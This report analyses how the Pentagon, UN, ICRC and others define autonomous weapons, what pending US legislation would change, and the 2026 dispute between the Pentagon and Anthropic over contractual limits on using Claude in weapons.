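Supervision does not affect whether the ICRC counts a weapon as autonomous, but it does affect what the ICRC would allow. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) notes that human operators supervise almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time, and it calls for a treaty that requires effective supervision.

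Unlike the other two definitions, the UN characterization requires that a system be able to engage a target in a way that kills. On the chair's reading, recorded in the United Nations transcript, a weapon meets this condition if it can kill. A Phalanx usually kills nobody when it destroys an incoming missile, but it could shoot down an aircraft with people in it, so it almost certainly counts.

The word "lethal" matters more for a weapon that cannot kill, such as a radio-frequency beam that only stalls engines. If that beam chose its own targets, the Pentagon would call it autonomous but exempt it from review. The ICRC's definition would also cover it if the beam counts as force, but the UN characterization probably would not.

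### Harpy: choosing a type of target

The crew that launches a Harpy chooses the area and the kind of signal it seeks, but not the particular radar it attacks. Just Security calls it only "arguably" autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. To call it semi-autonomous, a military service would have to argue that the crew had selected all the radars in an area as one "specific target group".

That argument is weak under the 2023 version, because "any enemy radar that switches on in this valley" describes a type of target within a place. If a crew sent a Harpy to destroy one radar it had already located, the drone would be acting as a semi-autonomous weapon. But a service would buy a Harpy mainly to find radars that nobody had located, so it would intend to use the drone autonomously and would need senior approval or a waiver.

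The UN characterization covers the Harpy for the same reason, since the drone itself selects which radars to attack. The ICRC's definition also covers it, because the Harpy clearly responds to a "generalized target profile", such as a vehicle's shape or a radar signature.

### LRASM: choosing a ship from a group

The Pentagon has treated LRASM as semi-autonomous. The Air Force declared the missile ready for use on its B-1B bomber in December 2018, and in March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had been required to undergo senior review, which fits that classification.

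The Pentagon reasons that people choose the target before launch. The crew selects a ship or a formation, and the missile uses its sensors to find it, as the 2023 directive allows for homing missiles. A particular flotilla counts as a specific target group, so the Pentagon still considers the operator to have selected the target even if the missile chooses which ship in the flotilla to hit.

Long before LRASM, the US military had accepted weapons that search for individual targets within a group selected by people. CNAS (2021) describes a version of the Army Tactical Missile System that would release six smaller munitions over a group of armored vehicles up to 190 miles away. People would select the group, and each munition would then search for and attack its own vehicle.

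Critics think the label doesn't fit because the missile does too much of the target selection itself. The physicist Mark Gubrud, a campaigner against autonomous weapons, argued in 2014 that LRASM would operate autonomously while searching for the enemy fleet. The distances involved support his argument. At 500 knots, a missile takes 24 minutes to fly 200 nautical miles. In that time, a ship moving at 30 knots can travel 12 nautical miles in any direction. Unless the crew sends an updated position, the missile may have to search about 450 square nautical miles of sea, which could contain other ships.

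The Pentagon can reasonably reply that an older missile that attacks the first ship its radar finds is semi-autonomous under the same glossary, and few people object to that. LRASM's better sensors should help it reject the wrong ship, so it would be odd if greater accuracy made it an autonomous weapon. But critics can answer that telling ships apart is what "selecting" means, and that LRASM does this with no person watching. The manufacturer and the Pentagon have not published how the missile chooses, so outsiders cannot tell how closely it follows the crew's choice.

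The semi-autonomous label is reasonable when a crew sends LRASM at a formation it has recently located. It would be wrong if the crew sent the same missile to search an area of sea for any destroyer of a given class, because a class is not a group. The missile's status under the UN characterization would also differ between those two attacks. If people must also determine the timing, as 日本時事新聞 reports, a missile that searches for a long time could again fall under that characterization.

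LRASM is harder to exclude under the ICRC's definition, which has no exception for groups of targets. The definition does exclude weapons that lock on to "pre-defined targets", which would leave out a missile looking for one particular ship. But it describes an autonomous weapon as one whose user cannot determine in advance who or what it will strike. A crew that fires LRASM at a flotilla of five ships knows it should hit one of them, but may not know which. On a strict reading, this makes LRASM autonomous, although the ICRC does not name it among its examples.

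### The drone that finishes the attack alone

A drone that only steers itself into a target its pilot chose falls outside all four definitions. The definitions give different results for similar drones that can also search for targets.

According to Just Security, Russia deployed the V2U drone in February 2025, and Ukrainian intelligence described it as autonomous. It can reportedly use AI to perceive, select and attack targets while jamming cuts it off from its operator. If so, the V2U is autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, and the UN characterization covers it whenever it chooses its own targets.

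Whether the Turkish Kargu-2 counts is less clear. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described its possible autonomous use in Libya's civil war, where it engaged convoys and retreating forces without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it was fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputed this and says a human operator performs the drone's precision strikes. The missing link doesn't settle the dispute, because a drone can lose its link after its pilot has chosen the target or before anyone has.

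An army might own a drone with a search mode but order its pilots never to use that mode. Under the Pentagon's definition, whether the drone counts would depend on how the service intends to use it. Under the UN characterization, it would depend on what the drone can do, unless people had chosen the specific target. The ICRC includes existing weapons that "have modes that function in this manner", so its definition probably covers the drone even if the mode is never used.

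Under the Pentagon's approach, a military service doesn't have to review a feature it will not use, but its orders can change within hours. Testers can check a capability more easily than an intention, but a rule based on capability also covers drones whose owners keep a pilot in charge. A drone's status under that rule can change too, since a software update can add a search mode.

### Software that recommends targets

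All four definitions leave out software that only recommends targets. In their Council on Foreign Relations article, Horowitz and Kahn place this software in the second of three stages of an operation, after the decision to start the operation and before the use of particular weapons. The ICRC also excludes such tools from the scope of its paper.

The UN characterization is the most likely to cover the software, because its words "operating together" can include loosely connected equipment, as EJIL: Talk! points out. If a drone acted on the software's choices without anyone's approval, the drone and the software together could meet the description.

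### Landmines and machines that learn

The landmine meets four of China's five conditions, more than any of the other five systems. A simple mine carries enough explosive to kill, works without a person, cannot be stopped once armed, and explodes whether a soldier or a child steps on it. It fails only the fifth condition, because it does not learn from its surroundings or develop beyond what people expect, so China's definition excludes it.

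The ICRC has no such condition, so it includes mines. The 2025 edition of the ICRC's paper calls them "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons, and adds that states adopted specific rules on mines because armies had used them with far fewer restrictions than other autonomous weapons. Sari leaves mines out. He is probably closer to the ordinary meaning of the UN wording, since it is odd to say that a pressure plate "identifies" a target. The ICRC's reading has the advantage that it doesn't depend on how sophisticated a trigger is.

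The ICRC's paper also covers machine learning, but as a reason to prohibit a weapon and not as part of the definition. If machine learning changes how a weapon works after someone activates it, the user may be unable to predict what it will do, and the ICRC considers that the weapon may then be indiscriminate by nature. The GGE on LAWS expert group's draft of December 2025 took a similar approach, with a request that states ensure a weapon could not significantly change its mission "without human intervention including through real-time machine learning".

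A ban on weapons that meet China's definition would affect none of the six systems, because none of them learns in the way that definition requires. A ban on unpredictable learning within a broad definition would not prohibit any of the six on this ground either, but it would stop an army from letting a successor to the Harpy change its own criteria for identifying a radar. Britain's 2011 requirement that a weapon understand its commander's intent excluded all six, as China's definition does.

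### What the breadth means for a ban

The philosopher Nathan Wood has argued since 2023 that many writers who discuss autonomous weapons have in mind something much rarer than the weapons their definitions cover. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), he observes that the Pentagon and ICRC definitions include ships' guns, missiles that home in on radars, some anti-tank weapons and many loitering munitions, as well as the machines of science fiction.

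Critics often argue that autonomous weapons cannot tell civilians from combatants, as the law of war requires. Wood replies that many weapons covered by the definition don't have to make that distinction. A missile that follows radar signals has to recognize a radar, which is much easier than judging whether a man in a field is a farmer or a fighter. This objection therefore cannot justify banning every weapon the definition covers.

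Wood accepts that such weapons make mistakes. An anti-tank weapon, for example, might attack a bulldozer where civilians are working with heavy machinery. In his view, that risk could make a particular attack unlawful, depending on the expected harm and the alternatives, but not the weapon itself. He concludes that the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants limits where and how armies may use these weapons, but cannot justify blanket bans on existing or near-future ones.

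His argument works well against a treaty that bans every weapon meeting its definition, but it has less force against proposals that define the weapons broadly and prohibit only some of them. At the expert group's September 2025 session, many delegations wanted a broad description and pointed out that a separate part of the text would decide which weapons to prohibit, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*.

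The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) shows how this would work. It supported the draft characterization and asked for two additions:

1. a ban on systems that the presence, proximity or contact of a person triggers, or whose target profile represents people;
2. a rule limiting all other systems to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships.

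The Phalanx, the Harpy and LRASM could all satisfy these two rules when they attack missiles, military radars and warships, respectively. The ban would prohibit an antipersonnel mine if the mine counted as an autonomous weapon. Its wording closely resembles the definition of such mines in the 1997 treaty. The second rule is meant for targets whose status can change. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service. A weapon programmed to attack that bus might arrive after the soldiers have left.

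So Wood and the ICRC disagree less about ships' guns and radar hunters than their views on the definition might suggest. Both think militaries can use these weapons lawfully under suitable limits, although the ICRC wants a treaty to impose more of those limits, including on how long an attack lasts and how large an area it covers. Their main disagreement is over weapons that target people.

The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of violations, especially against wounded or surrendering soldiers. Wood answers that the law protects soldiers who clearly express an intention to surrender, and that machines can already recognize raised hands and discarded weapons. He also points out that the law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them, so a helicopter crew does not have to notice every wounded soldier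 that someone in the trench would see.

Wood's comparison is partly fair, but the helicopter crew can still hold its fire at the last moment. A commander who releases an autonomous weapon has to judge in advance every strike it might make, including one an hour later on someone who was fighting when the weapon took off and has since been wounded. A weapon that reliably recognized surrender and injury would reduce this difficulty, but its reliability would have to be tested under battlefield conditions, and none of the four definitions sets a standard for those tests.

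## Can the President or Congress change the definition?

Both the President and Congress can change the definition. The President can order the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09, as Donald Trump did in June 2026, and the new text needs no vote or public comment. Congress can write a definition into law, which the Pentagon could not change by itself. So far Congress has required only notices and reports, all of which depend on the Pentagon's definition. Senators introduced several bills in 2026 that would go further, but the annual defense policy bill, which might include their wording, was still not law in early December.

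### An internal order

The directive is an order from the Pentagon's leadership to the organizations below it, not a statute or a federal regulation that binds the public. Kathleen Hicks approved the 2023 version as Deputy Secretary, and any later Deputy Secretary can replace it. The Administrative Procedure Act makes most agencies publish a proposed rule and consider comments before adopting it, but the act exempts military functions. Civil society groups got their briefing on the 2023 version on January 30, five days after Hicks approved it.

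The Pentagon could change which weapons need senior review without changing the sentence that defines an autonomous weapon. If it deleted the glossary line that stops a type of target from counting as a "specific target group", a crew that sent a Harpy drone to attack any enemy radar in a valley could say that it had selected the targets. The drone would then count as semi-autonomous, and a service could buy it without review by the three senior officials. A new exemption would also let a service skip the review. Most of the 2023 changes were of this kind, as the definition lost one word while the exemptions grew.

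The legal review is a little better protected because separate directives on purchasing and on the law of war also require it, but those directives are internal orders too.

### The update that the President ordered

Trump signed the White House memorandum, NSPM-11, on June 5, 2026. It covers AI across the military and intelligence agencies and replaced Joe Biden's October 2024 memorandum on the same subject. It gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive. After that, the Pentagon must review the directive every year, whereas directives can normally remain in effect for ten years.

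The memorandum defines 11 terms, including "reliability" and "chain of command", but not "autonomous weapon" or any other kind of weapon. The updated directive has to be consistent with the memorandum's general policy. That policy requires agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which an official could cite as a reason to exempt more weapons from review. It also requires them to make sure that the AI they adopt is controllable, meaning that people can monitor it and "take corrective action as needed". Another official could cite that requirement to justify tighter rules, because a drone that nobody can recall after launch fits it badly.

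The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 version appears to be the last public one. In late July, Tan wrote in Just Security that the 90-day period was still running. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued an update without releasing it. If it has changed the directive, the defense committees in Congress should know, because the law entitles them to notice within 30 days. Outsiders are unlikely to be able to enforce the deadline, because the memorandum states that it creates no rights against the government.

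Tan wanted the update to address "agentic warfare" as well as scattered target groups. The company Scale AI uses the phrase for AI systems that plan and carry out multi-step actions, and it is unclear where these fit among the directive's categories. Tan also expects autonomy to move from individual weapons to networks of linked machines, which would make any definition that begins with "a weapon system" harder to apply.

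A President, unlike a Deputy Secretary, can also give the Pentagon and the CIA the same definition and the same review for an armed drone. The directive binds only the Pentagon, but NSPM-11 is also addressed to the CIA. Trump could have done this in NSPM-11, but he instead told each agency to bring its own policies into line with the memorandum.

### What Congress already requires

Congress has legislated on the subject three times, each time in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defense policy act that it passes every year:

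- Section 251 of the act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive.
- Section 1066 of the act for fiscal year 2025 requires yearly reports, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of "lethal autonomous weapon systems".
- Section 1061 of the act for fiscal year 2026 requires notice when the Deputy Secretary waives the senior review.

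Under these laws, the Pentagon decides which weapons count as autonomous. The 2024 provision concerns the directive, so Congress did not need to define an autonomous weapon. A waiver under the 2026 provision exists only if the directive would otherwise have required a review. The 2025 provision uses its own term, but its reports cover only weapons that have come up for senior review or received a waiver, so a weapon that a service has classified as semi-autonomous would probably never appear in them.

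The Pentagon could therefore reduce the number of weapons in the reports without breaking any law. If it counted a type of target as a specific target group, radar-hunting drones would no longer need senior review and so would no longer appear in the reports. Congress would learn of the change up to 30 days after it took effect and would have to pass a new law to reverse it.

The 2026 act followed the same pattern for AI in general. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, it created a steering committee through which senior Pentagon officials will write the department's policy on advanced AI. Congress left the content of that policy to the officials.

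### Three bills and their definitions

Between June 2 and June 8, 2026, Democratic senators introduced at least four bills on military AI. Three of them, by Mark Kelly, by Adam Schiff, and by Chris Coons and Jack Reed, each define an autonomous weapon system. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would ban the use of AI to target nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association. The association also lists a proposal by Elissa Slotkin, S. 4113.

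#### Kelly: the Pentagon's old wording

Kelly's S. 4682, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, uses the Pentagon's 2012 wording to cover weapons that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". Enacting it would fix that wording in law, but with a different kind of review. Only weapons "capable of independently selecting and engaging targets without human supervision" would need this review. Before a service fielded one, the Pentagon's director of operational testing would have to certify it, after a team of testers had tried to jam, spoof and mislead it.

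Suppose the Army buys a swarm of drones to hunt enemy tanks while a soldier watches and can call them off. The 2023 directive requires senior review of the swarm, because it is autonomous and isn't defending anything. On the natural reading of Kelly's bill, the swarm would need no certificate, because a person supervises it. Now suppose the Army buys a drone with a search mode that it forbids its soldiers to use. The directive exempts this drone from review because the Army doesn't intend to use that mode. Kelly's bill would require a certificate, because it applies to what a weapon is capable of.

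A strict reader could object that the swarm would also be capable of working unsupervised if the soldier walked away, as would the Phalanx gun. The bill's last section more or less covers the gun, since it states that nothing in the bill prohibits weapons designed to intercept incoming threats when human supervision is part of the design. It has no similar sentence for supervised weapons that attack.

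To certify a weapon, the testing director would have to find that it allows "ultimate human responsibility", which includes a person's ability to supervise it, intervene or stop it. But the weapons that would need the certificate are those that can act without supervision. The bill avoids a contradiction with the phrase "when appropriate given system design", which it uses four times. The testing director would in effect decide what was appropriate, much as the senior officials now decide what counts as "appropriate levels of human judgment".

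Kelly's bill would leave the senior review in place, so a radar-hunting drone could need both the three officials' approval and the testing director's certificate. The bill would also require retesting after any significant software update, whereas the directive requires a new review only if the weapon "substantially" differs.

#### Schiff: one function is enough

Schiff's S. 4697, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, covers a weapon that can "identify, select, or engage targets" without further intervention by an operator. The Pentagon's definition covers only weapons that both select and engage targets. Under Schiff's bill, any one of the three functions is enough, so a homing missile that recognizes ships by itself would count as autonomous even if the crew had chosen the ship.

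Schiff also kept the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category, including its allowance for weapons that find and identify possible targets on their own, so the same missile would meet both definitions. The bill exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they have no "capability to function as an autonomous weapon system", and a missile that identifies targets on its own has that capability under the bill's definition. Read literally, the exemption would cover very little, and almost every homing missile that uses AI would have to go to the three officials. Schiff may not have intended this, since another sentence in the bill, about supervised weapons, goes back to "select and engage".

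The bill is narrowed further because it would require review only for weapons that use AI to find, rank, recommend or attack targets. It takes its definition of AI from a 2020 statute, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions. It is hard to say whether a gun with a 1980s computer fits that definition.

Schiff's bill would put much of the rest of the 2023 directive into law. It copies the definition of a specific target group, including the rule that a type of target doesn't count as one, and keeps the directive's three officials for each stage of review. But it tightens the exemption for supervised defensive weapons, which would need review if their engagement zone included densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure. A gun that would stay exempt on a ship at sea would probably need review if it protected a base next to a town.

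The bill would also restore the lost-communications rule that the Pentagon dropped in 2023 and extend it to autonomous weapons. A drone that lost its link could attack only targets that an operator had already selected. But the wording lets the operator select a general class of targets, so a jammed drone could still attack radars if its crew had chosen radars in advance.

#### Coons and Reed: the definition without the glossary

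The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* would put the Pentagon's 2023 definition into title 10 of the US Code, which contains most of the statutes on the armed forces. It would also state that the definition includes weapons an operator can override. Its sponsors are Senators Coons and Reed, the senior Democrats on the Senate's defense spending subcommittee and Armed Services Committee, respectively. Another 2026 Senate bill uses the same definition with the same addition.

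The Coons-Reed bill does not define a semi-autonomous weapon or a specific target group. The Pentagon's glossary defines both, and those definitions determine whether a missile fired at a flotilla is autonomous. If they remain outside the statute, the Pentagon could still change which weapons count as autonomous by editing its glossary, without any change to the definition in title 10.

The bill would change the review more than the definition. The under secretary for research and engineering would be the only official to approve a weapon before prototyping or formal development, and would consult the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs before approving it for fielding. The under secretary for policy, who now takes part at both stages, would have no role. Each approval would last three years. Weapons that the Pentagon had exempted under the directive would also need approval, unless one of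 the bill's own ten exceptions covered them.

One of these exceptions is looser than the directive's, because it would exempt supervised weapons that fire at objects to intercept sudden or massed attacks even if they were not defending a crewed base or ship. Another is much tighter. A weapon that nobody continuously monitors, such as a Harpy on a long search, would have to pass the review, and the Secretary would also have to find it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. The Secretary would then notify the defense committees and wait 30 days, during which any of them could object. A court might not enforce the objection, because the Supreme Court held in 1983 that one chamber of Congress cannot overrule the executive branch by itself, and a committee has a weaker claim than a chamber.

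Under the current directive, the Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review in an urgent case but not the legal review. The Coons-Reed bill would instead let an under secretary temporarily waive an updated legal review, and it has no provision for waiving the main review.

The bill also applies to any "artificial intelligence capability" that the Pentagon uses. That would seem to include the Maven Smart System, which recommends targets and is outside the current directive, and it might also include a program that sorts invoices. The senators probably meant to cover targeting software, since the bill provides for reviewing how a system selects targets. But one of the bill's ten exceptions is for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, and the Pentagon could argue that this exception applies to targeting software such as Maven.

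#### What would need review

The table applies the three bills to the six systems compared in the previous section. The answers are interpretations of each bill's wording. Under Kelly's bill, "review" means the testing director's certificate.

| System | 2023 directive | Kelly | Schiff | Coons and Reed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | No: exempt | Probably not: a supervised interceptor | No, unless its engagement zone includes populated areas or essential infrastructure | No: exempt |
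| Harpy | Yes | Yes | Yes, if its software counts as AI | Yes, and a committee could object if nobody monitors it |
| LRASM | No, if the Pentagon's view is right | Unclear: the bill doesn't explain "select" | Probably: it identifies ships itself | Unclear: the bill has no entry for target groups |
| Drone with terminal guidance | No | No: the pilot selects the target | Arguably: its software completes the attack | Only if its software counts as an AI capability |
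| Targeting software | No | No | No, unless it is part of a weapon | Unclear: perhaps exempt as a non-weapon |
| Landmine | No: excluded by name | Unclear: the bill has no exclusion for mines | No: a simple mine uses no AI | No: excluded by name |

All three bills would cover the Harpy. They differ most over missiles and drones whose targets a person has chosen, and the Pentagon buys these weapons in quantity. The "or" in Schiff's bill would probably send more weapons to the senior officials than any change the Pentagon has made to its definition since 2012.

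### The defense policy bill for fiscal year 2027

Bills on military AI rarely become law on their own. Their sponsors usually hope to get the wording into the NDAA, and in June 2026 some partly succeeded.

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the NDAA 18 to 9 (Breaking Defense, 2026), and its Republican chairman, Roger Wicker, reported the bill to the Senate on June 15. The Arms Control Association found that the bill's sections on autonomous weapons largely follow the Coons-Reed bill and include substantial parts of Kelly's. The Republican majority accepted these sections into the base text. Kelly contributed the requirement of "ultimate human responsibility" (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

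Since the Coons-Reed bill copies the Pentagon's definition, the committee's version probably does too. The Arms Control Association says the committee's text would write the existing review into law. The Coons-Reed bill would have changed who conducts that review, so the committee may have altered that part. The text would also require the testing director to check weapons against enemies who adapt, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. If the cut goes through, the director might struggle to test many weapons, whatever the definition.

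The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, H.R. 8800, on June 4, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The bill leaves the definition of an autonomous weapon to the Pentagon. It would direct the Pentagon to revise its directive on autonomous weapons to cover AI that helps plan operations, develop targets or recommend attacks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

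Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". He said that the Pentagon had used AI to plan strikes in the war in Iran, and that planners were now asking it which targets to attack and with what, as well as how to hit one target. People with different expertise check each other's work in an ordinary planning staff, but an AI system's reasoning is very hard to follow.

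The House proposal most directly addresses the problem of an officer taking two seconds to approve a target that software recommends. It would require the Pentagon to write guidelines for the software, but not necessarily to hold a senior review. The three senior officials would review the same weapons as before.

| Proposal | Source of the definition | Effect on review |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly's bill | Statute, in the Pentagon's 2012 wording | Adds a certificate for unsupervised weapons |
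| Schiff's bill | Statute, with a wider wording of its own | Adds many AI-guided weapons to the senior review |
| Coons-Reed bill | Statute, in the Pentagon's 2023 wording | Replaces the senior review and may add AI software |
| Senate committee's NDAA | Statute, probably in the Pentagon's wording | Writes the review into law |
| House committee's NDAA | The Pentagon | Adds guidelines for planning and targeting software |

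The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) was available by December 8. It provides for a joint explanatory statement, in which negotiators from the two chambers usually explain a compromise. The titles on procurement and research list sections on autonomy in unmanned surface vessels and on autonomous defenses against small drones, but none of their headings refers to defining or reviewing autonomous weapons in general. The negotiators may still have kept the Senate committee's language, because Coons and Reed drafted theirs as an amendment to acquisition law, which would normally belong in a later title. Before any of the bill becomes law, both chambers must pass the same text, and the President must sign it or Congress must override his veto.

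### Should the definition be in a statute?

Supporters of a statute generally don't want the rules to depend on the department that has to follow them. *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published in October 2026 by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, urges Congress to write safeguards into the 2027 NDAA. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) interprets both chambers' bills as largely an effort to check the Pentagon's power over policy, after disputes about the war in Iran and the firing of senior officers. Bill Bender, a retired lieutenant general and former chief information officer of the Air Force, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that using AI to plan missions and choose targets "begs for legislative oversight, at a minimum".

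Executive policy on AI can be short-lived, as when NSPM-11 replaced Biden's memorandum after less than two years. The Pentagon's definition has lasted much longer. Its substance stayed the same through the Obama, Trump and Biden administrations, although only habit and the Pentagon's own judgment protected it. Sudden change to the definition is therefore mostly a future risk, which the new yearly reviews increase. The exemptions, which determine which autonomous weapons need senior review, have been less stable.

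If Congress copied only the one-sentence definition, as Kelly did, the Pentagon would still control the terms that give the sentence its meaning. Schiff's bill would put more of the definition into law, because it also copies the supporting definitions and the exemptions. None of the three bills clearly takes the first decision away from the service that wants the weapon. Coons and Reed even kept the rule that the working group advises only when a service asks.

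A statute could also loosen the rules. The Coons-Reed bill would make it official policy "to maximize uses of autonomy" as far as practicable, and it exempts more defensive weapons than the directive does. A future Congress that wanted weapons faster could remove the review, and the Pentagon could not restore it with the force of law.

The Trump administration prefers to keep the matter inside the executive branch. NSPM-11 makes commanders and the heads of agencies responsible for AI, which the Council on Foreign Relations contrasts with leaving responsibility to outside regulators. Horowitz and Kahn, who worked on the policy under Biden, also object to the dozens of pages of detailed rules in the Senate's bill. Tan proposes changes for the Pentagon to make, and he argues in his article's title that its definitions need an update, not an overhaul. These people disagree about much else, so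 the preference for agency control isn't simply a preference for fewer rules.

Their best argument is expertise. The definition works together with exclusions, exemptions and a glossary, so a small change in one place can have large effects elsewhere. The 2026 bills are good evidence of this. The "or" in Schiff's bill nearly cancels its exemption for semi-autonomous weapons, Kelly's definition might cover landmines, and the Coons-Reed bill covers AI software in one subsection and may remove it from coverage in another. Introduced bills are often rough, and congressional staff and Pentagon lawyers could fix all of these problems before a bill passed. But correcting a mistake in an enacted law would take another law, whereas a Deputy Secretary could correct the directive by signing a change.

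Bender favors oversight but has a related worry, as he expects restrictions to be hard to loosen in time as the technology improves. The United States similarly argued to the United Nations in 2024 that technical criteria in a definition could become obsolete. That risk is a reason to keep levels of autonomy and particular sensors out of a statute, but it is a weaker objection to the words "select and engage", which have stayed in use through several generations of software.

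The Pentagon can act in weeks, but it took more than ten years to replace the 2012 version, and nobody outside the department has seen the update that was due in September. That record weakens the argument that the Pentagon should set the definition because it is faster. Congress passes an NDAA every year, and LawAI calls the act one of Congress's "most powerful tools for shaping AI policy". Three NDAAs in a row included a provision on autonomous weapons. Those provisions dealt with notices and reports, however, and the two parties can agree on those more easily than on a definition that separates one kind of missile from another.

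Congress could write the current definition, glossary and exemptions into law as a minimum, and let the Pentagon add weapons to the review but not remove them. The Pentagon could then respond quickly to a new danger, but it would need Congress's approval to exempt a new class of weapon. That would be a drawback if the Pentagon had good reason to think an exemption safe, as it did in 2023 when it exempted supervised defenses on uncrewed ships.

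A lighter option is to require the Pentagon to give notice before it changes the directive, instead of up to 30 days afterward. Schiff's bill would require it to publish any revision of its AI principles at least 30 days before the revision takes effect. Applying the same rule to Directive 3000.09 would leave the Pentagon in charge of the definition but give Congress and the public time to debate a change before it took effect. Urgent cases would not have to wait, because the Deputy Secretary can already waive the senior review for a particular weapon.

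## Can a company set its own definition by contract?

A company can define an autonomous weapon in a contract, and the definition then limits what the customer may do with that company's product. It doesn't change which weapons need senior review, and it lasts only as long as the customer accepts it. In February 2026 the Pentagon stopped accepting Anthropic's definition because it wanted to use Claude, the company's AI model, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or use in "fully autonomous weapons", so the Pentagon labeled the company a security risk and signed with competitors on looser terms.

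### "Fully autonomous" and "autonomous"

Anthropic's *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) describes fully autonomous weapons as systems that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and "automate selecting and engaging targets". The Pentagon's 2023 term covers any weapon that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Both definitions depend on selecting and engaging targets, but Anthropic's also includes the word "entirely".

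Anduril has marketed its Altius drone with an "operator on the loop", according to Just Security, meaning that a person watches and can step in. Used that way, it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system in the Pentagon's terms, and it would need approval from three senior officials because it attacks rather than defends. But on the plainest reading it is not "fully autonomous" in Amodei's sense, because a person is still watching. The Army could have run such a drone with Claude without crossing Anthropic's line, but it would still have needed the officials' approval.

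The wording is open to other readings. Many academics say a person is "in the loop" only if that person approves each attack, and by that definition the Altius might well take humans out of the loop. If the commander who orders the mission also counts as part of the loop, hardly any weapon is fully autonomous. Neither side appears to have published the clause they were negotiating, which may have been more precise.

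Amodei also praised "partially autonomous weapons, like those used today in Ukraine". Some of those weapons, such as the drones that reportedly found their own victims near Bakhmut, are autonomous rather than partially autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

In its objection, Anthropic was defining a job that it thought Claude could not yet do safely. Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defense, but that today's most advanced AI models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He said the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work together on making them more reliable.

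The Pentagon and Anthropic may have been arguing over a use that did not exist. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude, or any similar model, in an autonomous weapon. Horowitz and Kahn write in their Council on Foreign Relations article that it is unclear what a large language model would add to such a weapon, because software that runs on a weapon needs to do a narrow task dependably.

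Meanwhile the military was using Claude to help choose targets. Neither definition covers this use as long as a person approves each target. Claude reached classified networks through Palantir's Maven Smart System, and the Washington Post reported that Claude was proposing targets in the war in Iran, according to Tillipman's *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026). The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that Amodei told Bloomberg he did not know whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren.

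### "Any lawful use"

Anthropic signed a two-year agreement with the Pentagon in July 2025, worth up to $200 million, to build prototypes. Google, OpenAI and xAI signed similar ones. In January 2026 Hegseth issued a memo on AI strategy that gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into its contracts for AI services and told it to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's limits were in both its contract terms and safeguards built into Claude, so the memo conflicted with both.

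The Pentagon held that the law already sets the limits. An autonomous weapon that used Claude would still have needed senior review and a legal review, but Anthropic's condition would have ruled it out even if officials had approved it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, argued that the military's rules could not be left to one private company (Toh and Mullins, 2026, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*). As under secretary for research and engineering, Michael is also one of the three officials who review an autonomous weapon before development.

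Late in the talks, the Pentagon offered new contract language, which Anthropic said made "virtually no progress" on either of its two limits. Amodei said the department threatened to remove Claude from its systems, label the company a "supply chain risk", and use the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove its safeguards. The act lets the government direct private industry for national defense. He pointed out that the last two threats contradict each other, since one implies that Claude is dangerous and the other that it is necessary.

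On February 27 Hegseth announced the supply chain designation, and President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon relied on two statutes, and Anthropic brought challenges in separate courts. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that a federal judge overturned the designation in August, while the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation in September, with one judge dissenting.

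### What the other companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the designation. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) lists "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" as one of the company's red lines. The contract clause on the same page is narrower. It allows use "for all lawful purposes" and bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

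That condition removes most of the limit. The 2023 directive's standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is looser than human control, and the clearest case in which American policy keeps a human in the loop is the use of nuclear weapons. It is hard to name a policy that would make the clause apply to an ordinary attack drone that the senior officials have approved.

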